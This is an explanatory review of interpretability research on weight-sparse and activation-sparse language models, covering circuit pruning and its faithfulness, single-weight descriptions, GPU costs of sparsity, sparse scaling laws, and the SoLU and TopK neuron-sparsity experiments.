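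Sparsity makes individual weights much easier to describe, but even in the best model most nonzero weights failed. Some failed because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string circuit scored −0.98 when the function could look only at the current token, because a quotation mark on its own doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could look back eight tokens. The descriptions also explain only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

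The string circuit uses only one of the double-quote neuron's four nonzero input weights, and the description of that weight scores 0.99. The descriptions of the other three also involve double quotes, in places such as dictionary entries, but one scores zero and another is for a weight whose effect is too small to measure reliably. The neuron's meaning is therefore fairly consistent, though broader than its role in the circuit.

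### What stayed mixed

In the more complicated circuits, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that are also used for other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful enough that training keeps it even when connections are scarce. Or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with the millions of features in a large sparse autoencoder. More width would fix only the second problem.

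Channel 83, which carries the quote type at the end of the string circuit, was among the nodes that kept a single meaning across all the training data. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers say they picked this example because it was unusually clean, and they describe randomly chosen nodes as only "somewhat interpretable". The models are also unlikely to represent very complex concepts.

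Other nodes carry information in the strength of their activity. The strength of channel 1249 separates flat lists from nested ones, so describing it as "active inside a list" misses how it works. To see how common this was, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much worse the circuit did on its task. Many circuits could still do their tasks, but the results were noisy. Some nodes that failed this test were still understandable, including one in the bracket circuit with separate levels for no list, a flat list and a nested list.

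This test also conflicts with the main measure of readability, which is circuit size. When the total number of parameters stays the same, sparser weights give smaller circuits, but circuits generally tolerated two-valued nodes better when the model had more nonzero weights. A model with fewer connections may therefore pack more information into the strength of each signal, making its circuits smaller but its individual nodes harder to explain.

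## Are the readable circuits the ones the model uses?

A circuit can be small, easy to explain and good at its task without matching what the full model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, February 2026) repeats the OpenAI experiments on smaller models and gives several examples. The mismatch comes from pruning, which switches off nearly the whole network. This changes how the remaining nodes behave, and the search for a small circuit can exploit those changes.

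### Repeating the experiment on short stories

Drori trained one dense model and three weight-sparse ones on simple English stories. The sparsest keeps one weight in 500. All four models have two layers, while most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight. In the first of three tasks, the model continues "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". In the second, the prompt has two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the right answer is the pronoun for the first name, here "him". The third task is to end a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

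On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is only a rough check of the original result.

The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends mainly to the beginning of the prompt, where the first name is. It writes a positive value if that name is female and a negative value if it is male, and a positive value lowers the score of "him".

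### A circuit for a task the model can't do

Drori then replaced the answers to the first task with nonsensical ones, requiring the next word to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. There is no reason to expect the full model to continue "when rita went to the woods," with another "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95 per cent. This circuit was larger than the one for the real pronoun task, which had about 10 nodes. But someone who saw only the larger circuit and its high accuracy would wrongly conclude that the full model could do the nonsense task.

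Circuits for the real tasks also had problems. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head attends evenly to the whole prompt, because pruning removed every node that determines where it attends. The circuit still works because the only values left for the head to copy are large on names and close to zero on other words, so their average still carries the name's gender. That shortcut isn't available in the full model, and an explanation based on the circuit would leave out the step of finding the name.

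Some nodes have different meanings in the pruned network and the full model. One is negative on female names in the pruned network but positive on male names in the full model. Another tracks the gender of the first name in the pruned network, but in the full model its value at the last token doesn't depend on that name. A third detects questions only in the pruned network. In each case, a description of the node based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model.

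The last problem appeared on prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. In the two-name task, Drori pruned on prompts whose names had opposite genders. On those prompts, using the pronoun for the first name works as well as using the opposite of the pronoun for the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

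The full model was right on 89 per cent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent of same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, which means they implemented only the second rule. The full model may contain a weak version of that rule, since it does slightly worse when the genders match, but a circuit that implements only the second rule still predicts the model's behaviour poorly.

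### Right for the wrong reason

This can happen when the effects of removed nodes cancel. Suppose three nodes contribute 2, 5 and −5 to the score of "she" relative to "he", for a total of 2. Removing the second and third nodes together leaves the total unchanged, so pruning would discard both as irrelevant, even though removing only the second gives −3 and reverses the prediction. A researcher replying to Drori's post argued that in a large network a search can produce almost any result by choosing which important nodes to remove together, which would explain the nonsense circuit.

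Normalisation can also make a few nodes appear to do what many do in the full model. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and before the final prediction, roughly by dividing it by its overall size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the number that decides between "he" and "she", and everything else in the stream has a size of 100. After rescaling, the deciding number is 10/100.5, or about 0.1. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and shrinks everything else to 10, the number is 1/10.05, which is also about 0.1, so the one node appears to have the effect of all ten.

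Drori found that the stream was smaller in pruned models just before the final rescaling. The remedy is to freeze the normalisation by running the full model on the same prompts, recording the numbers it divides by, and using them in the pruned model. In the example, the single node's contribution would then be only about 0.01.

With frozen normalisation, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so rescaling had been hiding a good deal of missing computation. But freezing it didn't make circuits reliably more faithful. On the two-name task, circuits found with frozen normalisation handled same-gender prompts better in a larger model and worse in a smaller one. Drori found this surprising and suggests luck may have played a part, since all 100 runs on a given model shared the same search settings.

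### Making cancellation harder

The reply to Drori's post also proposed a stricter way to prune. The search still chooses which nodes to keep, but instead of removing all the others at once, the random version removes a different subset of them each time. The adversarial version uses a second search to look for the subset whose removal raises the loss most. If nodes contributed 2, 5 and −5, it would remove the 5 and leave the −5, which exposes the cancellation. This second search can make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting noise in individual prompts, so the reply recommends requiring it to use one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

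Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this idea on a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and learns which pieces matter for each token. They then pruned the pieces for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning left 6 pieces and adversarial pruning left 150. They tested both circuits by switching off the remaining pieces in three ways:

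| Circuit | All others off | Others off by random amounts | Others off in the most damaging way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The smaller circuit looks better than the full model on the first two tests but fails badly on the third, so random removal was not enough to expose the problem. Braun and colleagues explain that the six pieces promote "her" but do not suppress other parts of the network that promote different words. Nothing competes with "her" when those parts are all switched off, but when some stay on, other words score higher.

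The six pieces do, however, closely match the two strongest routes in the larger circuit. One route carries the gender of "princess" forward to the next word, and the other signals that a pronoun is likely after "lost". The small circuit therefore identifies real parts of the computation but leaves out most of it. The larger circuit is much harder to read. It takes 150 pieces to explain one word in a small model, and the team did not try to interpret them all. Even with all 150, the worst-case test still pushed the probability below that of the full model.

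When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that the result casts some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. Similar worries predate sparse language models. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. The same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* tested three published circuits on the inputs where the circuits differed most from the full model. This was a search for bad inputs, whereas Braun and colleagues searched for bad combinations of missing parts. A circuit could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

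### What Gao and colleagues had conceded

Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were "not fully faithful" by the standard of causal scrubbing, a test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Under this test, the model's performance must not change when a node's value is swapped for one that the explanation treats as equivalent. It also must not change when a node that the explanation treats as irrelevant is given any value it takes on ordinary text.

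The string-closing circuit illustrates the first condition. If any positive value in a channel means "double quote", then replacing a weak positive value with a strong one should make no difference. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits met this condition on some tasks but not others. For the second condition, they used a weaker substitute, mean ablation, which sets a node only to its average value. Early experiments suggested that the full condition would be much harder to meet.

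Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average, which may be a value the node never takes. For example, a node that is always −1 or 1 may have an average of 0. Gao and colleagues accept that such values can put a model in states it doesn't normally enter, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than help it. If so, mean ablation would tend to make circuits look worse than they are. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing the circuit's own nodes ruined performance.

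The argument is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches a vast number of combinations for the ones that help, so it can find the exceptions even if they are rare. Removing the circuit's nodes from the full model doesn't settle whether the model uses the circuit either, since a node can be essential in the full model and still do a different job there than in the pruned circuit.

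However, Drori's evidence against mean ablation is indirect, because most of these experiments set the removed nodes to zero instead. Drori chose zeroing because it gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The mean-ablated circuits would have had about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Another commenter reported that mean ablation usually gave smaller circuits in their own experiments, so the effect on size is also unsettled.

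Gao and colleagues had a good reason to prefer mean ablation to activation patching, which swaps a node's value between two paired prompts. In one task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name but give the variable different types. Patching would miss the nodes that copy the name, because their values are the same in both prompts. Mean ablation removes the name, which shows that the model needs it.

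A good replacement measure is hard to design. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when each one was removed, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and may just keep the network working normally, as a constant would, so Drori doubts this is a fair test.

Drori limits the conclusion to pruning and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Nobody has yet shown whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning is faithful, which Drori names as a next step. Until someone checks, the sixteenfold difference measures how few nodes can do a task alone, which may be far fewer than the model uses.

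### Testing one weight in an intact model

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim's single-weight test, described earlier, avoids this kind of pruning by changing one weight at a time. In Lin, Chanin and Hanna's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026), Marin-Llobet describes the aim as writing a short program that predicts when a given weight matters. OpenAI hasn't released the training data for its sparse model, so the two researchers tested its weights on a public collection of Python code.

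For each weight, a language model proposes 100 functions, based on the places that account for 90 per cent of the total change in predictions. The test combines a function's recovery with its inverse score, the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else:

s = min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

and a weight passes if s is at least 0.75. A function with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse score of 0.3 gets 0.7 and fails, because too much of the weight's effect lies outside the places it picks out.

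A function unrelated to the weight would score about the share of places where it is true. If it is true in 40 per cent of places, restoring the weight there should undo about 40 per cent of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere about 60 per cent, so s is about 0.4. Because functions may not be true in more than half of all places, the expected score for guessing is at most 0.5.

The best of 100 functions can still score well by chance on the text used to write it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored it again on ten separate samples of new text. In the sparse models, about 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples. In Pythia-70M only 47 per cent did, so more than half of the variation came from the choice of text.

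The earlier figures, 15.0 and 9.6 per cent for the two sparse models and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent for the dense ones, are robust rates. A weight counts towards these rates only if its description passes on new text and its score stays clearly above what an uninformative description would get.

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent. That range appears to include every weight whose description passes on held-out text, even if its score does not stay clearly above that baseline. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. Those figures are consistent with a single check on new text, which lets more descriptions pass by luck. Stricter checks lower all the rates but widen the relative gap, because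 they eliminate almost all of the dense models' passing descriptions.

The pass rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points across the four language models tested, and more capable models found more good descriptions. The four networks ranked in the same order with every language model, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks is much more reliable than any estimate of how many weights are readable in total.

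### What the weights add to a neuron's label

Descriptions of single weights can correct a label that is too simple. The neuron for verbs of speech in Drori's sparse model has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects, because the effects of the rest were too small to measure. Six raise the neuron's activity on words such as "said" and "whispered". Three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and one appears to lower it on "would" and "could", although its description fails the test. Seven respond to punctuation, and the other three to narrower patterns such as the word "as". The label "speech verbs" fairly summarizes when the neuron is active, but it leaves out the weights that keep the neuron from responding to similar verbs.

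Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also argue that the great majority of parameters in sparse models are interpretable, because a weight of zero needs no explanation. This is a very weak standard, because if one weight in a thousand is nonzero, 99.9 per cent of the parameters would count as interpretable even if nobody could explain a single connection.

### Readable weights, doubtful circuits

Both studies examine the same family of models. The pruned circuits of Drori's sparse models often behaved unlike the full network, but these models still have far more weights with reliable descriptions than Drori's dense model. Individual units can therefore become easier to interpret even where the explanation of a circuit is wrong. The single-weight test is less affected by the problems with pruning because it leaves the rest of the network on. The effects of many removed nodes cannot cancel out, and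 the residual stream keeps roughly its normal size.

Because the test keeps the rest of the network on, removing either of two weights that do the same job may have little effect, so the test can underestimate the importance of both. It also can't show how described weights combine to produce a behaviour. Researchers who join several good descriptions into a circuit would still need to test that circuit in the full model, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that long nested lists would cause mistakes. For now, the evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to read is stronger than the evidence that it gives people correct accounts of whole circuits.

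## How far can weight-sparse models grow, and at what cost?

All the weight-sparse language models that researchers have interpreted so far are small. Most of the OpenAI models would have about 400 million weights if they were dense, so keeping one in a thousand leaves about 400,000 nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found that wider models can be more capable and easier to interpret. But widening a model also takes more computation, because today's chips normally do the same work for a zero as for any other weight.

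### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues compare their models on pretraining loss and on average circuit size across the 20 coding tasks. Lower is better for both. The models with the best combinations form a curve, or frontier, along which lower loss always comes with larger circuits.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero shrinks a model's circuits but raises its loss. Widening the model improves this tradeoff, giving smaller circuits at any given loss. If the wider model also keeps the same number of nonzero weights, its loss and its circuits both shrink.

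Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons and has 40,000 nonzero weights, or ten per neuron. Doubling both dimensions while keeping 40,000 nonzero weights leaves only five connections to trace per neuron. The wider matrix can still do everything the smaller one did, since the new rows and columns can stay empty, and each weight has four times as many possible positions. Gao and colleagues note that it takes roughly k log M bits to specify which weights are nonzero, where k is the number of nonzero weights and M is the total. Each doubling of width quadruples M, which adds only about two bits per nonzero weight, however large the matrix already is, but also quadruples the number of positions to process.

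This evidence covers only width, because the number of layers stayed constant. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it didn't improve the frontier. This is a problem for any plan to reach high capability through long training.

The doubts about pruning also apply to the frontier. Drori showed that pruning can find circuits the full model doesn't use. A wider model gives the pruning search more nodes to choose from, so some of the apparent gain from width could come from the search rather than the model.

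Gao and colleagues also say that it remains a challenge to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Why chips don't skip the zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of the gap comes from how graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, multiply matrices.

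A GPU does most of this work on tensor cores, specialised circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers called tiles. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores, compared with about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, mainly the CUDA cores.

A GPU can skip a tile only if every weight in it is zero. A 64-by-128 tile has 8,192 weights, so if one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the average tile contains about eight nonzero weights. If these are scattered at random, fewer than one tile in 3,000 is empty, so the tensor cores have to process nearly the whole matrix.

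CUDA cores can pick out the nonzero weights one at a time, but they are about 16 times slower than tensor cores. In theory they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1 per cent. If the time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights below that point, a matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand would run only about ten times as fast as a dense one, though it needs a thousandth of the arithmetic.

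A chip designed for sparse models would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never match a dense chip. The wiring needed to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units.

### Faster programs for sparse matrices

One compromise is to place the zeros in a regular pattern. Recent Nvidia chips support 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and can process such matrices up to twice as fast. Gao and colleagues tried this and generally got less than a twofold speedup. With this method, raising the share of zeros from two in four to 999 in a thousand brings no further speedup.

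Other researchers are writing better kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first kernel to beat dense multiplication on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory when about half the weights are zero and the zeros can be anywhere. The kernel fits as many weights as possible into the 2:4 pattern, moves most of the surplus, about 18 per cent of the nonzero weights, into empty slots elsewhere, and handles the remaining 1 per cent or less separately. It is designed for generating text with a finished model, so it doesn't speed up training.

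Lu and colleagues aim to remove 50 per cent of the weights because removing many more from a finished model ruins it. In one test of Llama 7B, an open language model, perplexity rose from 5.47 with all the weights to 6.88 with half of them removed and 68.8 with 70 per cent removed. Gao and colleagues can set many more weights to zero because their models adapt to the zeros during training.

Sparse storage has an overhead too, because it must record the position of each nonzero weight. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a common format called CSR needs about 1.5 times the memory of the dense matrix when half the weights are zero. By the same arithmetic, it would need only about 0.3 per cent of the dense matrix's memory if one weight in a thousand were nonzero. Extreme sparsity therefore solves the memory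 problem for a finished model, but making the model fast is harder. The same study found that, on a small Nvidia computer, most of its kernels for freely scattered zeros were slower than dense multiplication even when most of the weights were zero.

Kernels that exploit activation sparsity, by skipping inactive neurons instead of zero weights, have had some success in speeding up training. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports up to 24 per cent faster training in experiments on models of around 1.5 billion parameters.

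### Why training stays dense

Training a layer takes three large matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output, and another passes the error back to its input. Both involve the sparse weight matrix, so a sparse kernel could speed them up. The third multiplies activations by errors to compute the gradient, which shows how each weight should change. It doesn't use the weight matrix, and its result has a value for every position in that matrix, including the zeros.

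The training procedure needs all those values, because a large enough update can make a zeroed weight nonzero again. The three multiplications take about the same amount of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most about three times as fast.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, also needs dense storage. Gao and colleagues use a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. A model with 400 million weights, 400,000 of them nonzero, therefore needs 2,000 stored numbers per nonzero weight. When they tried keeping averages for only the most important weights, the models trained noticeably worse.

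Removing weights gradually adds to the computation needed for training, because sparse kernels save little during most of the removal phase. For the largest and sparsest models, this phase takes up 80 per cent of training instead of half.

Gao and colleagues think all these problems can be solved, but they doubt they can scale up drastically without more research on efficient training. They suggest estimating which weights to keep, or spreading the choice over many steps, to avoid computing a full gradient at every step. A simpler optimiser could reduce the storage. They also tried making the dense phase much shorter by removing most of the weights within the first few training steps, and got a similar final loss.

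Other savings are smaller but easier to get. Sorting a matrix's weights to find the largest is slow, so Gao and colleagues search for a cut-off value that keeps the right number of weights. Many neurons in their models stop working during training, and reviving them would reduce wasted computation.

They are also interested in a mixture of experts with sparse weights inside each expert. Besides saving compute, this might make the model easier to read, because inactive experts can't interfere with the current calculation. The model might then be able to have more nonzero weights without its circuits becoming entangled.

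### What scaling laws say about sparse weights

Engineers have studied sparse weights for longer than interpretability researchers have, mostly in the hope of making models cheaper to run. The starting point for language models is a scaling law from Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*:

L = (a_S (1 − S)^b_S + c_S) · (1/N)^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c.

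L is the loss, S is the share of weights that are zero, N is the number of nonzero weights, and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Sparsity appears only in the first bracket, so it multiplies the part of the loss that depends on model size and does not change the effect of data. Because of the constant c_S, adding more zeros eventually stops reducing the loss.

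Frantar and colleagues fitted the law to 48 language models and 112 image models, with up to 85 million nonzero weights. They then tested it on a language model with 2.3 billion weights, three-quarters of them zero, and the predicted loss was close to the actual loss.

The law also gives the size of the dense model that would match a sparse one trained on the same data. The table lists these sizes for the language models and shows what happens if the chip processes every zero.

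| Share of weights that are zero | Equivalent dense size, per nonzero weight | Total weights, per nonzero weight | Extra computing if zeros cost full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 2.16 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 8 | 3.0 times |

A nonzero weight is therefore worth more in a sparse model than in a dense one, which supports the idea that the placement of weights carries information. But the total size grows much faster than this benefit. One nonzero weight in a thousand is far outside the range of these experiments, about seven halvings beyond the last row. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when only one weight in 64 was nonzero, so the benefit may have stopped growing by then. If it levelled off at a factor of about 3, a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand would need about 330 times as much computing as its dense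 equivalent.

That extrapolation is rough but falls within the range that Gao and colleagues give. Processing zeros could therefore account for most of the extra computing time. Even with kernels ten times as fast, a sparse model would still take about 30 times as much computing time to run as a dense one.

Chips can process regular patterns of zeros more easily, but these patterns give up some of the benefit of sparsity. At 75 per cent zeros, each remaining weight is worth 2.16 dense weights if the zeros can fall anywhere, but 1.62 if exactly one weight is kept in every group of four. An interpretable model built on such patterns might lose some of what it gains from width, although nobody seems to have measured the effect on circuits.

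### Longer training favours more zeros

For a given number of nonzero weights and a given training budget, the law also gives the sparsity with the lowest loss. If zeros cost full price, the best share of nonzero weights falls with the length of training:

1 − S_opt ∝ (C/6N)^(−b_D/(b_D + b_S)).

C is the training budget in arithmetic operations, and C/6N is the number of tokens that a dense model with N weights could process within that budget. Long training favours sparsity because a dense model of fixed size gains less and less from more data.

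For the language models, setting half the weights to zero becomes worthwhile at about 70 times the compute-optimal training length for a dense model. If chips could skip the zeros without overhead, it would become worthwhile at less than three times that length.

This advice conflicts with readability. Sparse models use their weights best when they train for a long time, but Gao and colleagues found that more training data makes circuits larger. The law predicts only loss, so a developer who followed it could end up with a sparse, capable model that is hard to read.

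### Newer laws and their limits

Frantar and colleagues count the nonzero weights left at the end of training. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, use the average number during training instead, and find that sparse and dense models then follow the same law:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E.

N̄ is the average number of weights in use, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Suppose a model has 400 million weights for the first quarter of training, falls steadily to 80 million over the next half, and stays there for the last quarter. Its average is 240 million, so it should reach the same loss as a dense model with 240 million weights, but end up a third of the size. Jin and colleagues tried more than 80 combinations of pruning schedule, sparsity and training length, and found that starting to prune 25 per cent of the way through training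 and stopping at 75 per cent was close to optimal.

Jin and colleagues tested models with 20 to 80 per cent of their weights at zero, and their law can't hold at much higher levels. The OpenAI models lose weights steadily over the first half of training, so their average count over the whole run is about a quarter of the starting number. The law therefore predicts that a model starting with 400 million weights would match a dense one with 100 million, a penalty of only four times. Gao and colleagues report a penalty of at least 100 times. Jin and colleagues also count savings they didn't make, because their software masks pruned weights but still does the arithmetic for them.

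Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, look at what happens when developers run out of new text and have to train on the same text repeatedly. Their law adds the effects of sparsity and repetition together:

L = A((1 − S)^ε + P S^μ)/N′^α + B/D′^β + E, where D′ = U + U R(1 − e^(−r/R)).

N′ is the effective number of nonzero weights and D′ is the effective amount of data. U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R controls how quickly repeats lose their value. R is 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 for models with half their weights at zero. Sixteen passes over 1.3 billion tokens are therefore worth about 6.8 billion new tokens to a dense model and about 9.2 billion to one with half its weights at zero.

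Wu and colleagues fitted the law to 500 training runs, in which up to 93.75 per cent of the weights were zero. When only data was limited, loss was lowest with 45 to 50 per cent zeros. Matching the best dense model was most efficient with about 60 to 75 per cent zeros. Developers who care only about capability and efficiency therefore have no reason to approach one nonzero weight in a thousand.

Their training method could still help readable models. It removes the smallest weights and brings others back at random, so it doesn't need a gradient for every zero weight to decide which should return. It is unknown whether this would produce circuits as small as those in the OpenAI models.

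### The larger sparse models are not the readable ones

Several weight-sparse language models are larger than OpenAI's, but their builders wanted efficiency and published no neuron-by-neuron or circuit-level reading of them.

| Study | Share of weights that are nonzero | Total size, including zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest | about 0.4 billion in most experiments |
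| Frantar and colleagues | 1 in 2 to 1 in 8 | up to 2.3 billion |
| Jin and colleagues | 4 in 5 to 1 in 5 | over 1 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 in 2 to 1 in 16 | up to 7.68 billion |

A neuron with 4,096 possible inputs has about four nonzero input weights if one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and 256 if one in 16 is. Even the sparsest models Wu and colleagues trained would therefore be much harder to trace by hand. They might still be easier to read than dense models of the same capability. Testing that would take few resources and would help show whether mild sparsity is useful at billions of weights.

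As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a larger weight-sparse language model designed to be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, used one of OpenAI's original models and Drori's small story model. A public replication by asher577, in *no_topk*, has a residual stream of 3,072 numbers, which is wider than in most of OpenAI's models, but it has only two layers. It keeps one weight in a hundred, or roughly 2.5 million, and was trained on a billion tokens of simple stories. Its description lists no findings about its neurons or circuits.

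### A readable model at the level of GPT-3

Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. When they announced the work, they set a more modest long-term goal: a fully interpretable model of moderate size, with "(say) a GPT-3 level intelligence". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of interpretable models up to that level and studying them as "model organisms", much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals.

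The plan depends on large dense models using some of the same circuit patterns as small sparse ones. If they do, researchers could learn the patterns in the readable sparse models and then look for them in frontier models. The evidence for shared circuits is preliminary and weak. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens that are hard for their sparse models are mostly the same ones that are hard for dense models, and the match was about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But some text is less predictable than other text, so the same tokens can be hard for two models that use different circuits.

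If each nonzero weight were worth 2.63 dense ones, as in the sparsest models Frantar and colleagues used for their scaling law, matching GPT-3's size would take about 67 billion nonzero weights. That is roughly a thousand times the tens of millions at which keeping models readable became difficult. The training text would also have to be much broader than Python code. OpenAI says its results don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

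Training a weight-sparse counterpart to GPT-3 would be expensive but possible. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations at six per weight per token. If sparsity multiplies this by 100 to 1,000, the total would be between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. On 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, training would take about three months at the low end and two and a half years at the high end. Better data and training methods since 2020 would reduce both training times, but for now only the largest AI companies could afford the experiment.

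## Do neurons stay readable when only a few are active at a time?

In small models, neurons do stay readable when only a few are active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues limited a language model to eight active neurons per layer for each token, and its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. No one appears to have tested such a strict limit in a large model, and a gentler version lost most of its benefit at about 50 billion parameters. Frontier models use a form of activation sparsity called mixture of experts, but it switches whole blocks of neurons on and off rather than individual ones. Researchers disagree about whether those blocks, or the neurons inside them, each have a single meaning.

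### A gentle limit that hid some features

Anthropic tried the idea in 2022 by changing one function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced a transformer's usual activation function with

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the sum that neuron i computes from its inputs. The fraction is the neuron's share of a total that always equals 1 across the layer, and neurons with large sums take most of it. Sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature with a neuron to itself gets through almost intact, since 4, 0, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, as 1, 1, 1 and 1, shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Spreading a feature out therefore weakens it, so training should favour giving each feature its own neuron.

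With the new function alone, models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step after the function, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. This raised the models' performance to that of ordinary ones of nearly the same size.

To compare readability, some of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two on about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model, at five sizes from one layer to 64. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 per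 cent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance.

Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. Larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or something about depth or training may weaken the effect.

The gains in the smaller models are also less clear than they look, because the normalisation step can undo the suppression. If a layer's only activity is a feature spread thinly over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it and normalisation enlarges it again. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU had hidden some features instead of removing them. The raters couldn't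 have noticed, since they saw only the strongest activations, measured before normalisation. Anthropic later added a note saying it had become more pessimistic about this way of rating neurons.

### Eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built applies a stricter rule. Each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where V_in and V_out hold the neurons' input and output weights. In the main model, TopK sets all but the eight largest activations in a layer to exactly zero, so no later step can bring them back.

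They scored 100 neurons from each model with the sorting test described earlier, in which guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

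The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement comes from limiting how many neurons are active, not from adding neurons. Width may also help a little, since the dense models' scores rise with it. That would fit the theory of superposition, because all the models trained on the same stories and the wider ones had more neurons to divide among the same features.

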